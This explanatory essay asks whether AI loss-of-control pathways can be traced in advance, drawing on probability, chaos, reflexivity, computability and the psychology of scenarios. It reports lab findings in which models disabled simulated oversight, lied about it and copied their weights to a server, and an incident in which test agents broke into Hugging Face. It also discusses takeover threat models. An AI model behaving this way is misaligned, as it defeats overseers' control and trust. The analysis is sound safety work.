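# Can AI loss-of-control scenarios be traced step by step in advance?

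## What does it mean to trace a loss of control step by step?

In AI safety, loss of control means a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is very difficult or impossible. It remains hypothetical. According to The Korea Times' *AI industry debate*, the mathematician Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that AI would eventually take control from humans. People who worry about this today are repeatedly asked to explain exactly how it would happen. Researchers disagree about whether anyone can do that, and about how seriously to take the warning if nobody can.

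In September 2026 the disagreement reached the general public. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, announced his resignation on X and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend (alignment science), replied that Coxon was right and put the chance of human extinction within ten years above 10%. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay asking the industry to slow down. *Are we losing control of AI?* in The Straits Times reports that he cited a July incident in which OpenAI agents under test broke into the AI company Hugging Face, and warned that a more capable swarm could take over the internet within six to twelve months if safeguards did not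 keep up. President Trump rejected new guardrails two days after the essay. Meanwhile, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar were proposing a legal pause on advanced AI development, so a good deal of policy now depended on whether the warnings were sound.

Coxon had no ready answer to "how exactly?". He wrote that he needed to work on explaining it, and added, "Unfortunately it is very difficult to convey specific scenarios." Gulf News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* also quotes Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security firm SentinelOne and a member of OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, who called the arguments "sci-fi" and thought they appealed to AI companies because they help with recruiting. He may be right about the companies' motives, but that doesn't show the arguments are wrong. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University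 who also holds a doctorate in microbiology, raised an objection that is harder to dismiss. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, he described appeals to an unfathomable superintelligence as "handwaving". He said they might do for a debate, but legislation needs a chain of physical evidence and measurable consequences.

Xing gave examples to support this. Building a virus depends on sequence, temperature, order and environment, and one misplaced part ruins the whole. Blueprints for chemical weapons are already on the internet, yet laws and supply-chain controls keep the weapons rare. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, added that nuclear facilities are not connected to the public internet, and that a scientific claim must be possible to prove or disprove. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute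 and a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, considered most of this irrelevant. He fears an AI that could start from almost nothing and end up with its own warheads, or something more advanced, without needing to seize existing ones.

The two sides were largely arguing about different things. Xing and Khlaaf named obstacles on particular routes, and Soares answered that his claim had never depended on those routes. Judging his answer requires knowing exactly what he claims and what kind of tracing his critics want from him.

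### What counts as a loss of control

The most widely backed definition comes from *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written by a team of over 100 experts whose work governments commissioned after the 2023 AI Safety Summit. The report describes loss of control scenarios as ones in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The last condition excludes cases where an agent strays from its task and an engineer then switches it off.

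Other definitions are less strict. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) quotes, for comparison, the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which describes humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. This wording doesn't require the loss to last, so two people using different definitions can agree on every fact about an incident and still disagree about whether control was lost.

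Bengio and colleagues hold that a loss of control would require AI systems capable enough to undermine human control, a propensity in those systems to use the capability that way, and a deployment that gives them the access to do it. They judge that current systems show early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at levels that would enable a loss of control. These signs come mostly from laboratories. In one study, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then gave false accounts of what they had done. In the same study, a model copied what the experimenters had presented as its own code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to a new server. However, models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computing, and agents lost track of their progress on longer tasks. A real loss of control would require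 systems to use many such abilities in sequence, over long periods and outside the laboratory.

That assessment dates from February 2026 and draws on tests of older models. The break-in at Hugging Face came five months later and hit a real company, which makes the remark that such behaviours typically fail in basic ways, or that people detect them, look less comfortable than it did. Even so, the people who raised the alarm in September did not claim that present systems could end humanity. Coxon told CNN that there is no extinction risk right now and that the worst current models could do is hack into something and damage infrastructure, as International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports. Hubinger called the risk from present models low, according to NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'*, and said that he was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive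 self-improvement, the process in which AI systems build better AI systems. (Extinction is a narrower matter than loss of control, since people could lose control and survive.)

So the disagreement is mostly about systems that nobody has built. That is a large part of why a step-by-step account is hard to give, since some of the steps involve a system that no one can yet examine. Bengio and colleagues themselves say the evidence lacks detailed threat modelling, which spells out how a given harm would come about, and they call the likelihood, nature and timing of the risk "unusually ambiguous". Xing's view is close to theirs on this point.

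What a step would look like also depends on how fast control is lost. Barrett and colleagues distinguish a decisive loss of control, an overt and quick takeover, from an accumulative one, in which threats and vulnerabilities caused by AI build up until some trigger point. They also report a distinction between active loss of control, in which the AI system works against human oversight, and passive loss of control, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight, for instance because they have come to rely on AI for decisions. The literature on "gradual disempowerment" develops the passive case. An active loss of control could in principle also be accumulative, with a system eroding oversight slowly over years. The loss of control chapter by Bengio and colleagues covers only active cases.

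Tracing a decisive takeover means putting events in order, such as a breach, a copy and a failed shutdown. An accumulative loss may instead happen gradually. Each handover of a decision to a machine could look sensible at the time, so an investigator might not find a single step at which control was lost.

### Pathways, scenarios and a general danger

A pathway is one chain of causes and events that leads from today's situation to an outcome. A scenario is a written account of one pathway, whether it is meant as a forecast, an illustration or a planning aid. (Bengio and colleagues use "scenario" more loosely, for a whole class of outcomes.) A well-known example is *AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project. In that scenario, according to Hindustan Times' *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?*, superintelligent systems marginalise people and exterminate them by the mid-2030s.

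A general danger is a claim that an outcome will or may come about by some pathway, without saying which. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement is a clear example. Its single sentence, signed by more than 350 researchers and executives, places the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war but mentions no mechanism. Soares's position is also a general danger, though a much stronger claim, because he thinks extinction is the most likely outcome.

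People who ask for a loss of control to be traced step by step may want a prediction, an illustration or a reconstruction. To predict is to say beforehand which events will happen and in what order, and a prediction fails if events go another way. To illustrate is to describe one possible path in order to show that the outcome can happen. An illustration fails only if one of its steps could not occur or if the steps would not lead to the outcome, even if events go another way. To reconstruct is to establish from evidence, after the event, which path was actually taken, and a reconstruction fails if the evidence fits a rival account equally well.

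The September argument shifted between these. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project gave a thin illustration when he told CNN's reporters that he could easily imagine a much smarter AI tricking a human into building and releasing a virus. The reporters' standard for comparison was Elon Musk's plan to put people on Mars, where one can ask whether a suitable vehicle exists. That is a question about a prediction. Xing's demand falls in between, because he wanted evidence that each step would lead to the next but did not ask for dates. Larsen's sketch did not supply that evidence.

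Pandemics show that people can succeed at one of these tasks and fail at another. In 2018 the World Health Organization put "Disease X", a placeholder for a pathogen that doctors had not yet encountered, on its list of priority diseases. In October 2019 the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security helped run an exercise called Event 201, in which an invented coronavirus passed from bats to pigs to people, starting on farms in Brazil and spreading around the world. Within months a real coronavirus pandemic was under way. The warning about the general danger was correct, and the exercise had illustrated it with the right kind of pandemic, but nobody had predicted the spillover event, the particular occasion on which the virus first infected a human. Scientists trying to reconstruct the virus's origin still argue over whether it came from animals or from a laboratory accident. No one foresaw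 the HIV pandemic either, but geneticists later traced the virus's main strain to chimpanzees in south-eastern Cameroon and to the early twentieth century.

The pandemic comparison has a limit that favours the sceptics. Those who warned of a new pandemic could point to 1918, SARS and a long record of viruses crossing from animals. No one has a comparable record of AI systems permanently escaping human control. Oren Etzioni, founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, drew a similar contrast in *AI could possibly end humanity* (Broad and Metz, 2026). Asked whether he worried more about an AI or a virus escaping the lab and killing millions, he said it was clearly the virus. The pandemic case shows that a warning can be sound even if its author cannot specify the path to disaster, but judging whether the AI warning is sound requires other evidence.

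### The arithmetic of paths

Three rules of probability govern how pathways relate to a general danger. The figures below are invented to illustrate the rules.

Take a pathway with three steps. An AI agent gets out of its test environment, with a probability of 50%. If it gets out, it copies itself to outside servers, with a probability of 40%. If it does both, everyone fails to shut down the copies, with a probability of 20%. The second and third figures are conditional probabilities: each gives the chance of an event on the assumption that the earlier ones have already happened. Multiplying them gives the chance of the whole pathway:

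0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.04, or 4%.

The pathway requires several events to all happen, so it cannot be more probable than any one of them. Each added detail, such as the month, company or country, either lowers the probability or leaves it unchanged. A scenario with forty specific events is therefore almost certain to be wrong as a prediction, though it may still be useful as an illustration.

The figures can be multiplied only because they are conditional. If the agent can copy itself only after escaping, the overall chance that it copies itself is 20%, and the overall chance that it does so and the copies survive is 4%. Someone who multiplies 50%, 20% and 4% gets 0.4%, a tenth of the correct answer, because this counts the escape three times and the copying twice.

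Suppose five different pathways lead to the same outcome, each with a probability of 4%. The outcome happens if at least one pathway occurs, so it is at least as probable as any single pathway. How much more probable it is depends on how the pathways overlap. If no two can happen together, the outcome's probability is 20%. If they are independent, meaning that one happening doesn't change the probability of the others, it is 1 − 0.96⁵, or about 18.5%. If they always occur together or not at all, it stays at 4%. A person can therefore consistently think that each scenario is improbable and that the overall danger is considerable.

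Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* objects that employees of AI companies attach percentages to extinction with no framework for assigning them. The rules of probability do not resolve this objection, because they only constrain how the figures must fit together and do not provide a source for them.

They do help to sort the critics' arguments, though. Khlaaf's point about the isolation of nuclear facilities, if correct, removes or shrinks one term in the disjunction and leaves the others unchanged. A correct objection to something that all the pathways share would weaken every term. Suppose that every route to disaster requires an AI that can improve itself without human help, and that the chance of anyone building one is 10%. Then the total cannot exceed 10%, however many pathways there are. Sauvik Das, who studies AI and cybersecurity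 at Carnegie Mellon, makes this kind of argument in The Pulse of NH's *What are the top threats posed by AI*. He has not yet seen a compelling account of how a catastrophe could materially happen, and his main reason for doubt is that he thinks shortages of computing power and high-quality data stand in the way of an AI improving itself beyond human control. Hubinger's fear is based on that same process, which he believes is happening faster than Anthropic expected. The two men could make progress on their disagreement by measuring how much AI systems speed up AI research, without tracing a path to extinction.

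## Why might the exact path be unknowable in advance?

Coxon's trouble conveying specific scenarios may come from ignorance that research could cure, or from limits that no research will remove. Writers on AI risk appeal to five such limits. A forecaster may be less capable than the system she wants to predict. Small causes may grow into large effects. Publishing a forecast may change the events it describes. The true path may be one that nobody has thought of. Mathematicians have also proved that no general method can answer some questions about computer programs. People often conflate these limits, but they rule out very different things.

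### Predicting a more capable agent

Vinge's principle, named after the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, is the claim that in a rich enough domain a less capable agent cannot predict the exact actions of a more capable one. *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, presents the usual argument using Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. If a spectator could always predict Deep Blue's next move, she could play at least as well as Deep Blue by making the move she expected it to make in her position. So if she plays worse than Deep Blue, she cannot always predict its moves. By building a program that played better than they did, Deep Blue's programmers likewise gave up the ability to always foresee its moves unaided.

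Yampolskiy (2019) generalizes the argument in *Unpredictability of AI* with a proof by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence, meaning a system smarter than any person, that person could make the same decisions and would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence. This contradicts the definition of superintelligence.

This argument counts against any claim to predict every decision, but it leaves room for predicting some of them. A weak chess player can foresee a grandmaster's reply when the rules leave only one legal move. Yampolskiy himself accepts that statistical analysis can do better than chance. A commenter on Arbital's entry correctly pointed out that anyone could in theory work through Deep Blue's computations with pencil and paper and arrive at its exact moves, so the principle must depend on limits of time and computing power.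 Forecasters do face those limits. One with a fast computer could run a copy of the system, but would also need the inputs it will receive in the world, which nobody has in advance.

The condition that the domain be rich also matters. Noughts and crosses is not a rich domain, because people can learn to play it perfectly. As Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out, even a perfect player can only draw against a human who knows the basic strategies. *Rich domain*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, defines a domain as rich for us to the extent that its possible strategies are too many and too irregularly arranged for us to find all the best ones, and that our knowledge of how it works does not let us easily rule out particular events or achievements. The entry ranks some examples from least to most rich: noughts and crosses as an abstract game, chess, Go, noughts and crosses in the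 real world, the human brain, the internet, and the real world as a whole. Real-world noughts and crosses ranks above Go because a player at a real table can bribe or distract her opponent, and the rules of the game do not limit that. An AI system that tried to escape human control would be acting on the internet and among people, a domain that easily meets the condition.

Vinge's principle applies only when the choices of a more capable agent determine what happens. In a passive loss of control, where people gradually stop exercising oversight, many of the important choices are human ones, and the principle does not imply that other humans could not foresee them. A system can also surprise people without being more capable than they are. Arbital notes that a less competent AI may search among possibilities that humans handle badly, and explains most anecdotes about surprising algorithms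 this way.

Research can reduce this kind of ignorance. Better tools make the forecaster more capable, and engineers can make a domain less rich by restricting what a system can do. If they learn to read a system's plans from its internal workings, they might see a move coming shortly before it happens. But even with these advances, a forecaster cannot predict every move of an agent that remains more capable than she and her tools combined.

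### Small causes with large effects

A system is chaotic if small differences in its starting state grow exponentially, so that two nearly identical starting states soon lead to quite different results. In pinball, for example, suppose a forecaster knows the ball's position to within a small error, e, and each collision with one of the round disks on the table multiplies the error by five. After n collisions, the error is e × 5ⁿ.

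If she starts with an error of a tenth of a millimetre, it grows to 2.5 millimetres after two bounces and 12.5 millimetres after three, so she no longer knows the position to within a centimetre. With an instrument a million times as precise, accurate to about the width of an atom, her error is about half a centimetre after the eleventh bounce and more than two centimetres after the twelfth. The millionfold improvement extends her predictions by nine bounces. *You can't predict a game of pinball*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, also concludes that atomic precision permits predictions to within a centimetre for fewer than 12 bounces. Measuring more finely still wouldn't get her much further. By Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, fixing the ball's position more precisely makes its velocity less certain, and the motion becomes unpredictable after a similar number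 of bounces.

Weather is the classic example of a chaotic system. Heninger and Johnson report in *Superintelligence is not omniscience* that after about ten days, weather simulations do worse than a guess based on past climate records for the same place. The records remain useful because the statistics of a chaotic system can be stable even when its particular states are unpredictable. In some systems, the statistics also shift unpredictably or depend on how the system started, and then even forecasts based on past records can fail.

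More research therefore improves prediction only slowly. In the pinball example, each tenfold gain in precision adds between one and two bounces to the prediction, however good the instruments already are, and some of the uncertainty is physical and nobody can remove it. It is less clear how far this applies to human affairs. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) says that markets are likely chaotic to some extent, but that chaos is difficult to prove in such systems.

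Chaos may limit a capable AI as well as the human forecaster, and AI Impacts uses this to argue against one type of takeover story. In that story, an AI confined to a box says something that makes its listener use a slightly different tone of voice with the next person he meets. This starts a chain of events that no human could follow and that ends with nanofactories able to kill everyone. AI Impacts calls such arguments ridiculous, because the chain would at some point pass through something chaotic, and the AI could not have known the outcome. It also argues that, where chaos in the neurons matters, even a perfect copy of a brain would stop matching the original within about a second, so an AI could not find the words to control someone by testing them on a simulation of that person. If this is correct, chaos rules out some takeover pathways, which strengthens the sceptics' case.

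Readers of Heninger and Johnson's post replied that a capable agent doesn't need to predict everything to act well. An expert pinball player keeps the ball in the parts of the table where she can control it. People cope with the weather largely by preparing for whatever comes. A player who sees the ball after every bounce and can correct its course needs to predict only one bounce at a time, so her error grows fivefold before she resets it, rather than by a factor of 5¹². AI Impacts gives the example of cloud seeding, which lets people partly control the weather if they adjust what they do daily. One commenter noted that such steering stops working when the agent loses contact with the system, and that other controllers can often cancel a small push. In a struggle over control of AI, humans would be among those other controllers.

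I think the commenters have the stronger argument about prediction. A person asked today for the exact path has to state every step before any of it happens, while an AI system pursuing a goal could see how each step turned out before choosing the next.

It is still unclear how large an AI's advantage over people would be. AI Impacts reports an argument by Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman that intelligence matters less over longer time horizons, where detailed prediction fails and everyone relies on rules of thumb. Barak and Edelman cite Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists have higher cognitive abilities than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. AI Impacts sees some merit in the argument but doubts their conclusion that humans assisted by narrow AI could compete with a superintelligence, because people are bad at many things that are not inherently unpredictable.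 Sotala argues more generally in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* that the existence of limits to prediction does not show that humans are near them. And if chaos made effective planning impossible for machines, it would also make it impossible for humans, yet humans have planned well enough to reach the Moon.

### Forecasts that change what they describe

Unlike a forecast of rain, a forecast of how an AI system could escape can affect whether it happens. If a published account describes an escape through a particular security flaw, the company may repair the flaw, and the forecast then fails because people took it seriously. An attacker may instead copy the method and help the forecast come true. Language models learn from published text, so the account may even reach the systems it describes. Social scientists call this feedback between a forecast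 and its subject "reflexivity". In the best-known example, given by the sociologist Robert Merton in 1948, a false rumour that a bank is insolvent leads its depositors to withdraw their money, which ruins the bank.

Sometimes no published forecast can be correct. Suppose a flaw has a 30% chance of leading to a breach if the company does nothing. The company will repair the flaw if a published estimate is above 10%, and the repair cuts the chance to 1%. Any estimate above 10% is then wrong because it prompts the repair, and any estimate of 10% or less is wrong because the chance stays at 30%.

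The problem comes from the company's all-or-nothing response. If the company instead removed half a point of risk for each percentage point in the published estimate, the forecaster could choose a number that accounts for its own effect. If she published 20%, the company would remove 10 points from the original 30%, and her forecast would be correct. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954 that such a self-consistent public forecast exists under fairly general conditions, mainly that people's reactions vary continuously with the forecast. Reflexivity therefore makes public forecasting harder without necessarily making it impossible.

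An opponent who wants the forecast to fail is harder to allow for. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) describes an artificial case in which a program contains a copy of the tool meant to judge it. The program runs the tool on its own code and does the opposite of the verdict, so it behaves badly if the tool judges it aligned. A real AI system working against human oversight would only need a reason to avoid the routes that its overseers had described and guarded. AI Impacts similarly calls markets "anti-inductive" because traders look for patterns and respond to them.

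Studies of how companies and governments respond to warnings would help forecasters account for those responses. But a more detailed and convincing forecast is more likely to provoke a reaction that makes it false. A forecaster can avoid this by keeping the forecast private, but then nobody acts on it.

People who publish a scenario as a warning usually hope it will turn out wrong. When it does, they can excuse the error by saying the warning worked, and critics are right to be suspicious of this claim. Someone who says a warning prevented an accident should be able to point to the repair, rule or cancelled launch that prevented it.

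### Possibilities nobody has thought of

The philosopher of science Kyle Stanford developed the problem of unconceived alternatives in his book *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006). Scientists often support a theory by eliminating its rivals, which is reliable only if the truth is among the candidates they have considered. Stanford argued from the historical record that it often wasn't. Scientists repeatedly accepted the best theory they could think of, and later scientists came to accept a different one that the earlier evidence supported about as well but that no one had conceived of at the time.

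One of Stanford's main cases is heredity. In 1868 Charles Darwin proposed that every part of the body sheds tiny particles, which gather in the reproductive organs and carry the parent's characteristics to the offspring. According to Stanford, Darwin did not consider that parent and offspring might resemble each other because both had developed from the same inherited material. Darwin's evidence had not ruled out that idea, and biologists took it up within a few decades. One reply is that scientists now search the possibilities more thoroughly than in Darwin's day, because there are far more of them and they have better instruments. That may be true in a settled field, but it is less reassuring about machines that nobody has built.

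People reason by elimination when they find an obstacle to each known way an AI could take control and conclude that there is no danger, or find a flaw in each known way of keeping control and conclude that disaster is coming. Either conclusion could be wrong, because there may be attacks or defences that nobody has thought of.

A possibility can be so unfamiliar that people would not recognise it even if they saw it. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* compares this to a person in the eleventh century looking at the blueprint for a modern air conditioner. He could examine every part of the drawing and still not know that the machine would cool a room, because he does not know the physics involved.

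An analyst can complete her list of pathways by adding "something else", which philosophers call the catch-all hypothesis, but it is hard to give that entry a probability. Take the earlier example of five mutually exclusive pathways whose probabilities add up to 20%. For each, she can ask what the steps are and how often similar steps have occurred before, but "something else" has no steps to examine. If she gives it 1%, the total is 21%, and if she gives it 40%, the total is 60%. She can't tell from her list which figure is closer to the truth.

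New evidence can't settle the probability of an unforeseen danger in the usual way. Suppose an AI system passes a safety test. To work out how the result changes the probability of danger, an analyst must know how likely a pass would be if the system were dangerous. She may be able to estimate that for a named pathway, but for a danger that arises in some way she hasn't thought of, the answer depends on what that way is. The philosopher Wesley Salmon raised this objection to calculating with a catch-all hypothesis, which covers every possibility not listed. He noted that named hypotheses can still be compared. If a piece of evidence is ten times as likely on one pathway as on another, it multiplies the odds of the first against the second by ten, whatever the list has left out.

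Statisticians can estimate the chance of seeing something new when they have many observations of the same process. I. J. Good published a method for this in 1953, based on an idea of Alan Turing's. It estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind as roughly the share of observations so far that are the only one of their kind. If 20 of 200 recorded AI incidents resembled no other, the next would have about a 10% chance of being of a new kind. This assumes that the next incident comes from the same process as the earlier ones, which would not be true of a first loss of control to a system more capable than any before it.

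Research can reduce this ignorance, because someone may yet think of a possibility that nobody has considered. It can also rule out whole classes of possibility at once. According to an Arbital passage that Yampolskiy quotes, even an arbitrarily smart agent should not be able to turn lead into gold with non-radioactive chemical reagents, because people understand the relevant chemistry so well. Xing's physical constraints on building a virus are useful evidence of the same kind, because they would hold however clever the builder was. But no amount of research will prove that the list of possibilities is complete, which safety engineers call the completeness problem.

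### What no program can decide

In 1936 Turing proved that no algorithm can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended this result to properties of what a program computes, as opposed to how its code is written. Under Rice's theorem, if some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether that program has it.

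Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, applied this reasoning to harm. Their proof is short:

1. Suppose there were a procedure, Harm, that took any program and any input and always answered correctly whether running the program on that input would harm humans.
2. Take any program T and input I. Write a new program that first runs T on I, in isolation from the world, and then does something that harms humans.
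3. The new program reaches its harmful part only if T stops. So it harms humans if T stops on I, and otherwise it does not.
4. Harm's answer about the new program would therefore also settle whether T stops on I. Since T and I could be anything, Harm would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible.

Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine could run any program, and conclude that no single algorithm can guarantee its containment in every case. They do not claim that every program is unpredictable, and they allow for approximate methods, though these would always have some chance of misjudging whether a machine is harmful.

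The proof depends on the words "any program". *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, points out that engineers want to know about particular programs. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is predictable. Likewise, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. The response also questions the proof's assumption about superintelligence, since engineers could in principle design a very capable AI that does not execute arbitrary programs. Even Yampolskiy, who is pessimistic about containment, remarks in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that the proof covers only arbitrary programs.

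Melo and colleagues say engineers can use this gap by starting from a small set of components with a proven property and combining them only by operations that preserve it. They also give a simpler construction for any model that is certain to stop. A second program, the judge, inspects each output before it leaves the system and replaces any it rejects with a harmless one, so the combined system always satisfies the judge. The construction doesn't supply a judge that can recognise harm, and Melo and colleagues say that defining one is the main difficulty in practice. They also warn that putting a safe model in a loop, as people do when they build an agent, can remove the guarantee that it stops.

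In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) accepts that engineers can in principle check a fixed, finite system by exhaustive search, though in the worst cases the search would be impractically long. He is mainly concerned with systems that rewrite themselves. Using Rice's theorem, he shows that for some methods of self-modification, no algorithm can decide for every starting program whether its safety status will stay the same after the next rewrite. He concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety.

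That conclusion goes further than the theorem supports, for the same reason as before. A system that alternates forever between two programs that engineers have verified never stops changing its behaviour, yet it is easy to prove that it stays safe. The theorem is evidence against a general-purpose test for every self-modifying system. A safety certificate for today's version also doesn't automatically cover its replacement, so anyone who relies on such certificates while AI systems build their successors needs a separate argument for each change.

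Research cannot overturn Rice's theorem, but it can expand the range of systems that engineers know how to verify. The practical obstacle is the number of possible inputs. Melo and colleagues note that a model with an input of L bits has 2ᴸ possible inputs. For 1,000 bits, that is more than 10³⁰⁰, too many for any computer to try. CSER also stressed that a program can be predictable in principle and still have consequences that its makers fail to foresee.

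### The path and the outcome

Vinge's principle rules out only exact prediction. A spectator who can't predict Deep Blue's next move still has just as much reason to expect it to win. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* treats this combination as normal when people think about an agent smarter than themselves. Yampolskiy agrees that people can often predict a system's overall behaviour without predicting its intermediate steps, but he concludes that unpredictability makes completely safe AI impossible. That doesn't follow, because a system's unpredictable actions are dangerous only if some of its available actions are dangerous. Nobody could predict Deep Blue's moves, for example, but it could only play chess.

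Chaos mostly affects the path and the timing. A meteorologist in London who cannot forecast the weather on a given day next July can still say that July will be warmer than January. However, some chaotic systems settle into different lasting states depending on small differences at the start. Nobody has shown whether the development of AI is like that, but if it is, one engineer's decision to look into an odd log entry might determine whether people keep control, and the outcome would be no easier to forecast than the path.

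A prediction can change the outcome it describes, and a warning is meant to do so. Anyone who predicts that humans will lose control of AI is also predicting that they won't respond well enough to prevent it.

Any claim about the outcome that depends on a complete list of possibilities is weaker because there may be some that nobody has thought of. This applies equally to the claim that AI is safe because every known route to disaster is blocked and to the claim that disaster is nearly certain because every known defence fails. Soares, who thinks extinction is the most likely outcome, therefore needs a reason to expect that defences nobody has thought of yet would fail too.

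The computability results reverse the usual pattern, in which the outcome is easier to predict than the path. Anyone who has a program and its input can trace its steps for as long as they like by running it, but no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program will ever do harm. Because this result only rules out a test that works for all programs, it gives no reason to reject a well-supported claim about one particular system.

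## What can a detailed scenario show?

Nobody can know the exact path to a loss of control in advance, but several groups have written detailed accounts of how it might happen. A scenario full of dates and company names should be harder to believe than a bare warning, because added detail can't make a story more probable, yet many readers find it easier to believe. Psychologists have studied this reaction since the 1970s, and their results help readers judge how much weight to give a scenario.

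### How detail affects judgement

In July 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations at some point in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that Russia would invade Poland and that the two superpowers would suspend relations, both in 1983. A break that comes with an invasion is still a break, so the second event cannot be more probable than the first. But in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Tversky and Kahneman reported average estimates of 0.14% for the break alone and 0.47% for the invasion and the break together. (These are geometric means, which keep a few very high answers from dominating.)

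The conjunction fallacy is judging a combination of events to be more probable than one of those events alone. The same forecasters estimated a 0.22% probability of a 30% fall in American oil consumption, but a 0.36% probability of the same fall together with a dramatic rise in oil prices. Students at the University of British Columbia estimated a 2.2% probability of a flood somewhere in North America drowning more than 1,000 people, but a 3.1% probability of an earthquake in California causing such a flood.

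In partial defence of the Istanbul forecasters, each saw only one of the questions, so none of them contradicted themselves. The mention of Poland also gave one group a possible cause that the other may not have thought of. If 0.47% was a sensible estimate for the invasion and the break together, then 0.14% for the break alone was far too low, and the group that gave it had failed to imagine a way it could happen. The experiment can't show which group was further from the truth.

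However, people also judge a conjunction more probable than one of its parts when they see both statements together. Tversky and Kahneman told 115 students about a Mr F., chosen at random from a health survey, and asked whether it was more probable that he had had a heart attack, or that he had had a heart attack and was over 55. The second option was chosen by 58%. When the second option instead combined Mr F.'s heart attack with a different man, Mr G., being over 55, only 29% of a new group chose it. The separate facts were as probable as before, but age no longer helped to explain the heart attack. Motives have a similar effect. Students who read that a suspect had killed an employee "to prevent him from talking to the police" ranked the claim as more likely than did students who read only that he had killed an employee. A scenario about AI consists largely of causes and motives, so this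 bias is likely to affect its readers.

Tversky later worked with Derek Koehler on a more general account, which they set out in *Support Theory* (1994). On this account, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different figures. "Death from an accident" covers the same deaths as "death from a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident", but people tend to give the second a higher probability. Tversky and Koehler call this unpacking. In their model, each description has some amount of support, meaning the strength of the evidence it brings to mind, and the judged probability of A rather than B is

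support for A ÷ (support for A + support for B).

Suppose, using invented figures, that a reader gives "people lose control of AI" a support of 1 and "people keep control" a support of 9, so she puts the danger at 10%. Someone then describes three ways of losing control, and she gives each a support of 0.6. The support for losing control is now 1.8, so her estimate rises to 1.8 ÷ 10.8, or about 17%, although she has learned nothing about how likely any of the three is. If someone had instead described several ways of keeping control and raised the support for that side from 9 to 13.5, her estimate would have fallen to about 7%. The theory describes how people judge and does not establish which estimate is correct. The 10% may be too low because she had overlooked real dangers, and the 17% may be too high because the three descriptions were vivid.

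Support theory also implies that when people judge more than two mutually exclusive possibilities one at a time, their probabilities tend to add up to more than 100%. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found this among political experts. For his book *Expert Political Judgment*, he tested scenario consultants' claim to businesses that imagining a wider range of futures cures overconfidence. He had experts work through scenarios about the Japanese economy and the break-up of Canada. According to the economist Bryan Caplan's summary in *Mind Wide Open*, the experts' probabilities added up to about 100% before the exercise, but the average total for Canada was 158% afterwards. The experts had raised their figures for events that did not happen, so their forecasts became less accurate.

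The exercise most misled some of the experts who usually forecast well. Tetlock divides experts into foxes, who draw on many ideas and change their minds readily, and hedgehogs, who fit events into one big theory. Foxes generally made better predictions, but foxes who specialised in the country concerned were the most easily led astray here. Hedgehogs were less affected because they tended to scoff at odd possibilities. Tetlock thinks the foxes were misled because the stories were vivid and plausible, and "it becomes increasingly taxing to keep all the other logical possibilities in focus".

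An expert can correct the total by dividing each probability by 1.58, but this does not correct the differences between them if some stories' probabilities were inflated more than others. Training may help more. The organisers of a later forecasting tournament taught some participants to generate scenarios and, in the same lesson, warned them against assigning mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that total more than 100%.

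### How writers build AI scenarios

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025. In its introduction, reprinted in *The AI 2027 Report* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean call it their "best guess" about the effects of superhuman AI over the next decade. They based it on extrapolated trends, wargames, expert feedback, experience at OpenAI and earlier forecasting successes.

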